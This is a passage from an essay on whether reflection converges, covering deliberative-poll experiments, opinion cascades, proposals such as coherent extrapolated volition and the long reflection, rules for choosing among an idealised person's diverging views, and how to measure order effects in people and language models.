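A rerun would also group each person with different people. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises three experiments, published in 2009, in which Cynthia Farrar and different colleagues tested whether this matters. They randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 groups, so chance determined which way each person's group leaned.

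The group's opinions affected individuals' later opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. In two of the experiments, the researchers also varied group size, whether members learned one another's survey answers, and whether the moderator was active or passive. None of these affected people's opinions. This is the best evidence that a deliberative poll would give similar results with other groups and other moderators, although the participants were more likely than most Americans to have finished college.

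These results are slightly surprising. Other participants do seem to change people's minds, so we would expect it to matter who they are. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event, and how good each argument was. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted changes of opinion.

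The booklet may explain why the results were stable. A group with no small-business owner still reads the case that one would make, and somebody will probably repeat it. Every group then hears much the same arguments, even if different people make them. If this is right, the stability depends partly on the booklet, which the three experiments did not vary. A better test would have two teams, one chosen by each side of the dispute, write separate booklets that both teams accepted as fair.

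Group composition is only one way that chance can affect a group's conclusions. Two groups that start with identical opinions might still diverge because a confident person spoke first in one of them. An experiment that compares groups by their starting opinions would miss this.

Deliberating groups may all shift in the same direction for a doubtful reason. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the amount the median juror had favoured before discussion. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours whoever argues for a higher award. Another jury hearing the same case would probably shift upward too, but that would be no reason to think the jurors would want the higher figure on reflection.

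### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Discussion can drive people further apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants talked only with people from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

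When discussion moves a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned, psychologists call it group polarisation. It makes people less likely to converge if they mostly talk to those who agree with them. Someone from Boulder might have reached a quite different view in a Colorado Springs group, and more discussion of the same kind would probably have widened the gap between the groups. A defender of wide reflective equilibrium can answer that neither group did what the method requires, because neither heard the best arguments for the opposing view from people who believed them.

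Luskin and colleagues looked for polarisation, homogenisation and domination in 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 pairs of a small group and an issue. Homogenisation means that opinions within a group become more alike, and domination means that a group's average moves towards the initial views of its men or its richer or better-educated members. The researchers scored all opinions from 0 to 1.

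They found very little of any of these. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, slightly less often than they moved away from it. They moved towards the views of their advantaged members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. Participants still changed their minds, with the average person's opinion on an issue shifting by 0.20.

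Luskin and colleagues suggest three features of deliberative polls that may explain why other formats sometimes produce stronger effects:

- Participants decide only what they think as individuals. A jury has to reach a verdict, and many citizens' juries, which are small panels that hear evidence on a public question, try to agree on recommendations. That gives people a reason to go along with the emerging majority.
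- Moderators discourage people from announcing which policy they favour, and nobody votes by a show of hands. People talk about what a policy would do and whether that would be good.
- Random sampling and random assignment put people with different opinions in every group, so most groups hear arguments on both sides.

Mixing opinions is the obvious explanation for the contrast with Colorado, where the organisers deliberately grouped people with their neighbours. The evidence that keeping opinions private matters is weaker. In the 2009 experiments, telling people how the rest of their group had answered the survey had no effect, although written survey answers may put less pressure on people than a vote in the room.

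Good rules might also prevent polarisation in groups that aren't mixed. Gronlund, Herne and Setala tested this by selecting people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration and varying who talked to whom. Luskin and colleagues cite later work by the same researchers as broadly consistent with their own results, but accept that there is little systematic evidence about any single design feature. The polls in their own study shared all three design features.

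Polarisation isn't always a distortion either. If ten people mildly favour repairing a bridge and then learn that it is close to collapse, they should all come to favour the repair strongly. Luskin and colleagues recognise this, and expect good deliberation to make some groups more extreme and others less so. They also propose judging how deliberative a format is by the amount of polarisation, homogenisation and domination. This may help identify bad formats, but it risks making the claim that deliberation rarely polarises people true by definition.

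Participants changed their minds in different directions, and after a weekend of deliberation their views were only slightly more alike. If they had all been approaching one view, their views would have become much more alike.

Even the slight fall in the standard deviation is ambiguous, because Luskin and colleagues measured it within groups and did not report how far apart the groups ended up. Suppose the standard deviation within groups of 15 falls from 0.245 to 0.232, while the spread of opinion across the whole poll stays the same. Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between their averages, so these averages must have moved apart. Their standard deviation would rise from about 0.07, which chance would produce when people are assigned at random, to about 0.10. If the spread across the whole poll also fell, everybody might instead have moved a little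 towards one view. The organisers of past polls could check this with data they already have.

### Early movers in parallel worlds

Outside organised discussions, people often learn what their own side thinks before they hear any arguments. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested how much this can affect which political party supports which position. In their first experiment, they assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten separate groups, or "worlds", and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. In two worlds, people answered independently. In the other eight, each person saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, and their answer then counted towards what the next person saw.

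The parties disagreed much more when people could see these signals. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 29 percentage points in the eight worlds with signals and about 10 points in the other two. On 13 of the 20 issues, which party was more likely to agree varied from world to world. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the positions were reversed.

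Chance differences among the first people to answer explain much of this. The party gap among the first ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later, and predicted that later gap better than the gap in the independent worlds did. If the first few Democrats happened to like an idea, later Democrats saw it as a Democratic idea and agreed with it, while later Republicans turned against it.

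In the second experiment, people had to say why a party might hold a position and predict which party would agree before giving their own opinion. This unintentionally weakened the influence of earlier participants. The first ten answers now correlated with later ones at 0.42, while answers from the independent worlds correlated with them at 0.69. Thinking about why a party might like an idea seems to have drawn people's attention to the idea itself, so even a little reflection may have reduced the influence of earlier participants.

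The worlds showed no sign of converging as more people answered, partly because of the experiment's design. In an earlier experiment on music, people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and a later analysis found that the separate worlds were slowly drifting back towards the choices people made independently. Each download of an unpopular song raised its count and made the next download more likely. Macy and colleagues showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few people breaking with their party usually changed nothing that later participants could see.

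Participants in these experiments did not exchange arguments, and people had few prior opinions on the issues, so the results concern first responses, not considered preferences. But a person may come to a deliberative poll with opinions she formed by following early movers. Researchers could test whether discussion removes that influence by holding the same deliberative poll with people from two worlds in which the parties had taken opposite sides. If the Democrats from both worlds ended up with similar views, discussion would have corrected for the early movers. If they still disagreed, each group's final views would depend on what ten strangers had happened to say.

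### Agreeing on what the choice is about

People who disagree about the answer can still agree about how the options relate to each other. Suppose that a third of New Haven's voters most want to expand the airport, then to maintain it, then to close it to passengers. Another third most want to maintain it, then to close it, then to expand it. The rest most want to close it, then to expand it, then to maintain it. Expanding then beats maintaining, maintaining beats closing, and closing beats expanding, each by two to one. Whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result, as the chair of Maria's committee could.

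The cycle disappears if the voters in the last third change only their second choice. If they see the question as how much air traffic to have, they will prefer a small airport to a large one. Maintaining the airport then beats both other options, so the order of the votes no longer matters. The voters' preferences are now single-peaked, which means the options can be lined up so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. When preferences are single-peaked, there is always an option that no other can beat in a two-way vote.

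Large groups never fit this pattern perfectly, so Farrar and colleagues measured how close the New Haven participants came to it. They found the ordering of options that fitted the most participants' rankings, then calculated the share of participants it fitted. For tax sharing, the share rose from 52% before the weekend to 80% at the end. Most of the increase came while people were discussing that issue, and the results were similar whichever issue they discussed first. For the airport, the share rose only from 77% to 81%.

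The airport participants began much closer to the minimum possible than the figure of 77% suggests. With three options, a ranking fails to fit a line-up only if it puts the middle option last. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, so a line-up with that option in the middle fits at least two-thirds of them, even if they rank the options at random. With four options, the guaranteed share is only a third. The improvement on tax sharing is therefore the more impressive result.

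Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean had found the same tendency in earlier deliberative polls, though they did not publish their paper until 2013. Farrar and colleagues report that the people who knew most at the end accounted for most of the increase, and that the increase was smaller on issues already in the news. They also report that discussion tended to reduce agreement on any particular ranking of the options, even as participants came to share a view of what the choice was about.

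This fits pluralism better than it fits the view that reflection leads everyone to the same preferences. It also helps anyone who has to turn several people's considered preferences into one decision, because a majority vote is then less likely to depend on the order in which people vote on the options. But a shared line-up might also depend on how the group reached it. Farrar and colleagues say that participants may work it out for themselves, learn it from one another or pick up the order that politicians conventionally use. A booklet that arranged the options by cost might have produced a different line-up, and a different compromise in the middle, from one that arranged them by how much freedom they left to each town.

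### After the participants go home

A deliberative poll usually ends with a questionnaire on the last day, while the arguments are fresh and the participants are still together. In 2019, *America in One Room* brought together more than 500 randomly chosen American voters to discuss five major national issues. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, James Fishkin, Valentin Bolotnyy and colleagues compared the participants with a control group about a year later and found that the two groups differed in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. They attribute these differences to a lasting increase in political engagement.

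A year is far longer than the six hours over which experimenters tracked the Transplant case's effect on people's principles. But a participant might stay more engaged, following the news more closely and voting for a different candidate, while her view on, say, immigration drifted back to where it began. To find out whether her views had reached an endpoint, researchers would have to ask her the same policy questions again, and preferably invite her to another weekend with a different group. Greater engagement might even make her opinions less stable, since someone who pays more attention to politics will keep meeting arguments that nobody raised at the event.

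## Proposals to act on very long reflection, and their rules for several endpoints

Several writers have proposed acting on what people would conclude if they thought about a question for centuries, though nobody has observed a group doing this. Most of these writers were concerned with what a very powerful AI system, or a civilisation able to fix its own future, should aim at. They didn't want people today to settle the aim, because people today may be badly wrong. Leaving the question to extended reflection avoids that problem, but if it has several endpoints, each proposal also needs a rule for choosing or combining them.

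### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this wouldn't really be helping Fred by giving him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also have to predict how people would change if they grew up further together, since nobody forms their values in isolation.

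Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how far such a prediction can be trusted. *Spread* is high when someone's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want a banana if she had one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. Clara's choice between nursing and the sea has spread, because it depends on which life she tries first. If she would also long for whichever life she had given up, it has muddle too.

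Spread covers two situations that call for different responses. An AI might give Clara even odds of choosing either life because it can't finish the calculation, in which case more computing power would help. But if her choice depends on the order of her experiences, even a perfect calculation would give two results. Waiting would produce a single result, but only because Clara would live through just one order.

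In Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree and with how strongly and clearly they want something, so a firm preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky thinks that would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with them. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

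He changed his mind about these rules within two days and left the change in the text. His objection was that if programmers build in compromise from the start, people who later want to remove it must compromise over how to do so. He therefore moved the rules to a list of arrangements that people might choose later, and described coherent extrapolated volition as a starting procedure for finding out which procedure people would want instead. He accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards, and that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect the result. He doesn't mind, provided humanity ends up somewhere nice to live. That is sensible if every endpoint would be acceptable by the standards of all the others, but if they conflict over what makes a place nice, we still need a way to choose between them.

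Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the condition about agreement. The AI would act to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about much else.

In the online discussion *CEV*, one participant argues that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates, because people differ so much in who they wish they were. Another suggests finding the coherent volition of humanity first and extrapolating it afterwards. This would leave less to reconcile, but the extrapolation would then start from a compromise that people reached while they were still ignorant. If the two orders gave different results, the programmers would have to choose between them.

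### Indirect normativity and small steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find the right goal, instead of writing the goal down. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to describe one such process exactly. Roughly, the process places a computer emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources, and adopts whatever values the emulated person eventually decides on. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

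This proposal has no rule for several endpoints, and following it would never reveal that there was more than one. It specifies one person, one environment and one course of reflection, so it returns at most one set of values. Different books on the shelf of the imaginary study might have produced another set. Someone could compare a thousand variants of the study, but would then need a way to combine their results. The emulated person could compare them herself, but the attitudes she acquired in her own study would influence her comparison.

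Christiano has since suggested idealising in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next, which Carlsmith finds reasonable. The early steps remove obvious problems, such as the danger of extinction or destructive conflict, and leave people better placed to decide what to do next. Christiano expects the approach to lose much of its value after a few steps, when the urgent problems are gone and people face hard questions about which idealisation is best. He adds that even the early steps may strengthen some of a person's conflicting desires at the expense of others. This is easy to see in groups, where an early reform can change who holds power.

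Approval at every step doesn't guarantee a single endpoint. Maria might approve of taking a month's leave to think about rationing. Once rested, she might approve equally of working on a children's ward or in a home for the elderly. Either job could lead her to approve of further training, and after ten years the two paths might end in opposite views about age, even though she would have approved of every step on either one. Small steps protect her from suddenly becoming someone she wouldn't recognize, but they don't ensure that diverging paths can meet again, which Newman's lemma requires.

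### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a proposal for a "long reflection", which doesn't rely on simulated people. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future to aim for, while avoiding irreversible actions.

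Ord hopes the reflection would find the true answer or, if moral questions have no true answers, one that people would converge on under ideal conditions. He allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes, in which case he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining points of view. He thinks humanity could act before finishing the reflection, as long as people are confident enough about the broad shape of what they want before each step that could fix much of the future.

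A civilisation that carries out the long reflection follows one route and never sees where others would have led. If everyone agreed after three hundred years, they couldn't tell whether arguments or schooling had produced the agreement. Nobody who began the process would still be alive, so some of the change in opinion would come from who was born and how their parents raised them. Humanity could split into separate communities and compare them later, as Macy and colleagues did with their parallel worlds, but the communities couldn't correct one another's mistakes in the meantime.

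A long reflection would also need rules, and MacAskill notes that preventing anyone from locking in their values may require locking in some institutions. Those institutions would decide who takes part, what children learn and which experiments count as irreversible, and any of these decisions might influence the endpoint.

### How likely people are to converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that we should not expect most people with power, even under reasonably good conditions, to form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

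They think present agreement is weak evidence. People with very different values all want health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can therefore both support a new hospital. With enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, but the second would see little good in it because hardly any preferences would be left to satisfy. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up plural marriage in 1890 under heavy pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

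Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have carried them far apart. Similar moral views today are therefore weak evidence that people would still agree after much more reflection. The comparison doesn't show that their views will diverge, because it assumes that nothing guides the walkers. Smith in 1994 and Parfit would have said that reflection guides people towards the same views, so more of it would bring them closer together.

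Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. It may have depended on who won particular wars, or on industrial economies that rewarded liberal values. Much of it also happened because mistreated people protested and organised, which animals such as chickens can't do.

Advanced AI could correct many factual and logical mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and beginning from a different starting point. But people would still begin with different values and trust different methods, so they might reach very different conclusions without anyone making an error. They might also choose differently trained AI advisers, or alter their own minds in incompatible ways.

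In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments in the essay, he raised his estimate to 5–10%. These figures estimate value, not the chance of convergence. According to Forethought, the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to converge and then trade with those who haven't. The essay that most directly examines convergence therefore relies on a rule for several endpoints.

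### Five rules applied to one farm

Ines has inherited a farm from her aunt. She can run it herself, rent it to a neighbour for five years and give the rent to charity, or sell it and give away the proceeds. Before deciding, she could spend a year working on the farm, a year volunteering in a clinic that badly needs money, and a year studying the wildlife in the farm's meadows. Suppose the year she does first has a lasting influence, and further reflection would never change the views she forms. The table shows how three idealised versions of Ines, who differ only in which year they did first, would score the options out of ten.

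| Idealised self | Run the farm | Rent it out | Sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm first | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Clinic first | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Wildlife first | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 6.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

All three would give a score of 3 to leaving the land idle. Five rules for acting on their views lead to five different answers:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Act only on what all three rank first | Do nothing |
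| Treat each self's first choice as permissible | Run the farm or sell it |
| Let Ines's higher-order preferences choose the procedure | Sell it |
| Average the scores | Rent it out |
| Let present-day Ines choose which self to trust | Run the farm |

The unanimity rule leaves the land idle, although all three selves think renting it out would be better. A milder version would permit any change that all three prefer to doing nothing, and renting is the only option that passes. But this version makes the outcome depend heavily on what happens by default. If the aunt's will had put a manager in charge unless Ines stepped in, and the three selves valued that as highly as Ines running the farm herself, two of them would veto every change, and the clinic-first self would have to put up with a farm she thinks worthless. Unanimity works better for ruling options out. All three would refuse a buyer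 who planned to bury chemical waste in the meadows, so Ines could refuse him without knowing which of them she would become.

Treating each endpoint as permissible fits the fact that none of the three selves has made a mistake. But it doesn't help Ines choose between running the farm and selling it, and it forbids renting, the only option that every self scores 6 or higher. It can also allow a foolish sequence of decisions. Ines could buy a tractor in spring because one self would run the farm, then sell up at a loss in autumn because another would sell. If she were unconscious and a cousin were deciding for her, he could pick whichever permissible option suited him.

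Averaging narrowly favours renting. The table gives the selves equal weight, but running the farm would win if the clinic-first self's weight fell below 30% and the others split the rest equally. Ines could base the weights on how many simulated reflections ended in each view, but those numbers would depend on which reflections someone chose to simulate. If each self instead voted for her favourite, running the farm would win by two to one. If Ines counted the farm-first and wildlife-first selves as one view, that vote would be a tie.

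Averaging also favours selves that give extreme scores. If the clinic-first self had given −10 to running the farm, its average would drop from 6.7 to 3.3, and the example doesn't show that her ten points mean the same as anyone else's. Bargaining doesn't require comparing scores. If failed talks lead to idleness, renting is the only one of the three options that leaves every self better off. But real groups, unlike imaginary selves, can gain by threatening to destroy what others value. With either method, Ines may find the result hard to care about, since none of her idealised selves thinks it best and each would accept it for a different reason.

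### Choosing the procedure, and choosing the self

A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how to form them. Ines believes that people judge best before they grow attached to anything, so she would rather start at the clinic than among her aunt's fields. If she chooses her route by that preference, she ends up selling. Yudkowsky includes a rule of this kind when he asks for wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

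The rule fits how people ordinarily treat their own judgement. A woman who knows that she always overspends when hungry may decide to shop after lunch, and few people would call that arbitrary. Her decision works because her view about when to shop changes much less with hunger than her view about whether to buy cakes.

Ines's view about procedures may depend on the order of her reading. Suppose that as a student she read a book on how attachment distorts judgement, and only later one arguing that nobody understands a life she hasn't lived. If she had read them in the opposite order, she would want to start on the farm. To decide which order to trust, she needs a view about how to form views about procedures, and that may depend on something she read earlier still. Her idealised selves can't settle the question, because each approves of the route that produced her. Yudkowsky describes the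 same difficulty when he says that nobody can ask what humanity wants without already having a procedure for asking.

The regress does no harm if the answers converge at higher levels. If both reading orders had led Ines to begin at the clinic, she could stop there. Someone studying her could count how many different decisions about the farm remain possible at each level. If the count fell from three to one, her higher-order preferences would have settled the matter. If all three decisions remained possible at every level, going up another would only postpone the choice. Ines could agree in advance to stop after two levels, but then her decision would depend partly on where she had set the limit. She may also care more about her aunt's fields than about any theory of good judgement, which is why Carlsmith asks why opinions on procedure should override everything else.

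The last rule ends the regress by letting Ines decide as she is now. On one version, she surveys her idealised selves and the lives they recommend, then chooses one self to decide for her, as someone might appoint a trustee. That self needn't follow Ines's present wishes. If Ines chooses the woman who knows every field by name, because she admires her, Ines will run the farm.

It may seem odd to idealise Ines because she is ignorant and confused, and then give her the final say. A defender can reply that reflection has already removed the options that rested on mistakes, so Ines chooses only among informed and coherent selves, none of whom has a better claim than the others to speak for her. Unlike averaging, the rule also keeps the decision close to what actually moves her. It doesn't let her change trustees whenever she likes, because after two years of farming she will have new skills,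 debts and commitments, which her idealised selves will have to take into account.

This reply works as long as Ines can understand the selves she is choosing between. She can imagine being a farmer or a volunteer. But if a self had thought for a million years and recommended something at what Yudkowsky calls a long distance, she would be choosing by its manner or by the small part of its advice she could follow. Her choice could also depend on which self she met first. She could test this by meeting them in different orders on different days and seeing whether she kept picking the same one. If she didn't, she would still have to decide, but she would know that a different order might have led her to choose a different life.

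Some people can't use the rule. An unconscious patient can't choose among her idealised selves, so her doctor would have to guess which she would have chosen, and that guess would be difficult for the same reason as the original one. Humanity has no single present self, so eight billion people would have to choose together among the endpoints of a long reflection, and they would first need to agree on how to count their votes.

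## When findings about short reflection carry over to long reflection

A rule for choosing among endpoints matters only if extended reflection has more than one, and no study has run long enough to find out. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers wait 15 seconds, deliberative polls usually last a weekend, and Benjamin and colleagues' students came back after a few weeks. Using these studies to predict what people would think after a century is a large extrapolation. Whether it is reasonable depends on what caused the short-run path dependence.

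### Causes that time removes and causes that it leaves

A little more time can correct some causes of path dependence but not others. If Maria underrates an argument because she read it at midnight, she can reread it in the morning. But one more morning won't undo the way forty years of nursing have shaped Clara's preferences. To tell such causes apart, we can ask whether the person can revisit the earlier step, whether seeing where other paths lead would help her, and whether reflection changes the standards she uses to judge that step.

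| Cause | Can she reopen the step? | Does seeing other endpoints help? | Do her standards change? | Likely effect of more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Yes, after rest | A little | No | Shrinks |
| Forgetting | Yes, with notes | Yes, as a reminder | No | Shrinks if she keeps notes |
| Missing information | Yes | Yes, it points to what she missed | Rarely | Shrinks |
| Tie between reasons | Yes, but the tie remains | It may reveal the tie | No | May last |
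| Irreversible commitment | No | Too late to act on it | Sometimes | May last |
| Change in the person | Only with her new outlook | She may dismiss them | Yes | May last or grow |

Some influences fade without any further reflection. *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift* reports a panel experiment in which people received facts about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Their factual beliefs stayed more accurate, but their opinions of the law typically drifted back within a few weeks. An order effect that faded like this would not prevent convergence. However, people still knew the new facts when they returned to their old opinions, and those opinions may themselves have depended on the path by which people had reached them. Other influences last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that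 opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect persisted for at least a month.

When reasons are evenly balanced, a small accident can decide a person's judgment, and thinking again only brings them back to the same balance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose verdicts on everyday dilemmas were least stable in borderline cases. In an experiment, letting people answer "undecided" can remove some of this path dependence, since those who recognise the tie can give that answer whichever route they took, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to act.

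Economists who discuss path dependence usually focus on irreversible commitments. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains that choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change. If Ines sells her aunt's farm in a bad year, thirty more years of reflection will not get it back. Changes in the person make it even harder to extrapolate from short to long reflection, because longer reflection allows more of them. If Clara becomes a nurse, she can read a letter from the version of herself who went to sea, but she will judge it by values she formed as a nurse.

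A single order effect may have several of these causes. To separate them, experimenters could add rest, notes and full information one at a time and measure how much of the effect remains. Whatever remains would be the part most likely to persist through longer reflection.

### Why two sessions are not enough

Suppose researchers give two groups the same arguments, in opposite orders, about whether age should count in allocating scarce treatment. After one session, support for counting age is 16 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. After a second session, the gap is 6 points.

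The gap fell from 16 points to 6. If it is shrinking to zero by the same proportion each time, a third session should leave a gap of about 2 points (6 × 6/16). If it is instead shrinking towards a lasting gap of 5, only the part above 5 shrinks. That part fell from 11 points to 1, so a third session should leave a gap of about 5.

| Session | Gap if it decays to zero | Gap if it decays to 5 |
|---|---|---|
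| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.09 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 5.01 |

Both predictions fit the first two sessions perfectly, and so do many others. If *L* is the lasting gap and *r* is the proportion of the rest that survives each session, then

gap after session *n* = *L* + (16 − *L*) × *r*ⁿ⁻¹

The researchers' two measurements don't determine the two unknowns, because any lasting gap *L* from 0 up to 6 fits the measurements if *r* is (6 − *L*)/(16 − *L*).

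A third session would help only if the groups were large. With support near 50%, researchers would need almost 5,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of telling a gap of 2.25 from one of 5.09. By the fourth session the predictions are further apart, and about 2,300 per group would be enough. Even these figures assume that the first two gaps are known exactly, but with 500 people in each group, the gap of 6 would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with real media in *Dynamic Persuasion*. They estimated that the effect of a short article or video could last up to a week, but concluded that measuring how several doses add up would take an unrealistic number of respondents.

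Real influences needn't fade at a steady rate either. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave study, 2,588 people took part in research on messages about climate change. After a week, 83% of the initial effect remained among people who had received three messages, compared with 32% among those who had received one. After eight weeks this difference had closed, and only 6–8% of individuals remained persuaded. Researchers who stopped measuring after a week would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect of repetition.

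The gap between the groups could also close for a while and then reopen if each order of argument gave more prominence to a different source. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe a pattern in which a message from a credible source persuades people more at first, but its effect fades more than that of the same message from a less credible source.

### Opposite shifts that cancel out

Even if the gap does reach zero, order could still affect some people's answers. In another invented example, 100 people consider whether age should count. Whatever the order, 30 say yes and 30 say no. Another 20 say yes only if they hear the lifetime argument first, and the remaining 20 only if they hear it second. Each order produces 50 supporters, so the average order effect is zero, but 40 people would have answered differently in the other order.

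An experiment that asks each person once can only set limits on the share of people affected by order. Let *p* and *q* be the shares who say yes in each order, and let *a* be the share who would say yes in both. Then *p* − *a* would say yes only in one order and *q* − *a* only in the other, so the share affected is *p* + *q* − 2*a*. The experiment can't measure *a*, but *a* is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and at least *p* + *q* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. When both orders produce 50% support, the share affected could be anything from 0 to 100%. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 survey, 24% rated Push and Switch the same in one order and 45% did in the other, so order could have affected as many as 69% of people.

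A summary figure can hide an order effect that is visible in the answers to each question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, discusses a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Clinton was called honest by 50% of respondents when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore was called honest by 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers about the two men barely changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

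Cancellation is easier to observe in language models, because researchers can rerun the same simulated respondent from the same start. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model Phi-4 answered questions about affordable housing, either directly or after writing a short explanation. When it explained first, 15.3% of its choices were less supportive and 14.4% were more supportive, but the average moved by only 0.011 points. Some of these differences were probably ordinary variation between runs, since 20.6% of choices also differed when the explanation came after the choice.

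With people, the nearest equivalent is to bring everyone back and reverse the order for half of them. If 10% changed their answers when the order stayed the same and 35% did when it was reversed, order would be the likely reason for the difference, even if the average answer stayed the same. Memory of the earlier session would hide part of the effect, so the difference would probably underestimate it.

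### Asking people by several routes

Suppose a hospital wants to know what local people would think about age and scarce treatment after long reflection. It can't observe that, but it can find out how far their answers depend on features of the route that nobody thinks should matter:

1. Randomly assign people to different routes, varying the order of the arguments and who wrote the booklet.
2. Hold at least four sessions, and let people reopen every earlier answer at each one. Keep the order the same for some people and reverse it for others.
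3. Once people have settled on a view, show them the rival endpoints and the best reasons given by those who reached them.
4. Report how far the results differ between routes and how many individuals switched, as well as the average.

Showing people rival endpoints lets them look for the point where their reasoning diverged, as Scanlon advises, but it can also encourage conformity. To check for this, the hospital could show half the participants only the reasons for each view, and show the other half both the reasons and how many people accepted each view. Some order effect may also remain, because people see their own endpoint before its rivals.

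*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers reporting measures designed for deliberative polls. They show separately whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group became more or less spread out, and whether people with extreme views softened them. An average doesn't separate these changes, and a group can keep the same average and spread while many of its members swap positions.

The spread between routes can matter more than the average. Suppose support for counting age averages 55% across routes in each of two towns, but ranges from 53% to 57% in the first and from 40% to 70% in the second. A hospital in the first town can reasonably say that most people there support the policy after this much reflection. In the second town, whoever chooses the route decides which side has a majority. A hospital there would do better to report this and to prefer a policy it can reverse.

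The procedure is expensive, and many people won't come back for later sessions, as Benjamin and colleagues found with their students. It also covers only the routes that someone thought to include. A hospital can randomise the order in which people hear two arguments, but it can't randomise long experiences such as forty years spent at sea.

### Language models in place of people

Simulated people don't get bored or drop out, and researchers can take them along one path of reflection, reset them and try another. A proposal such as coherent extrapolated volition would need some way to predict the results of reflection that nobody has carried out. But a simulation can replace an experiment on real people only if the simulated people begin with the views real people hold and change them in the same ways. Three studies from 2026 compared simulated deliberation with real deliberation, and the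 simulations did badly.

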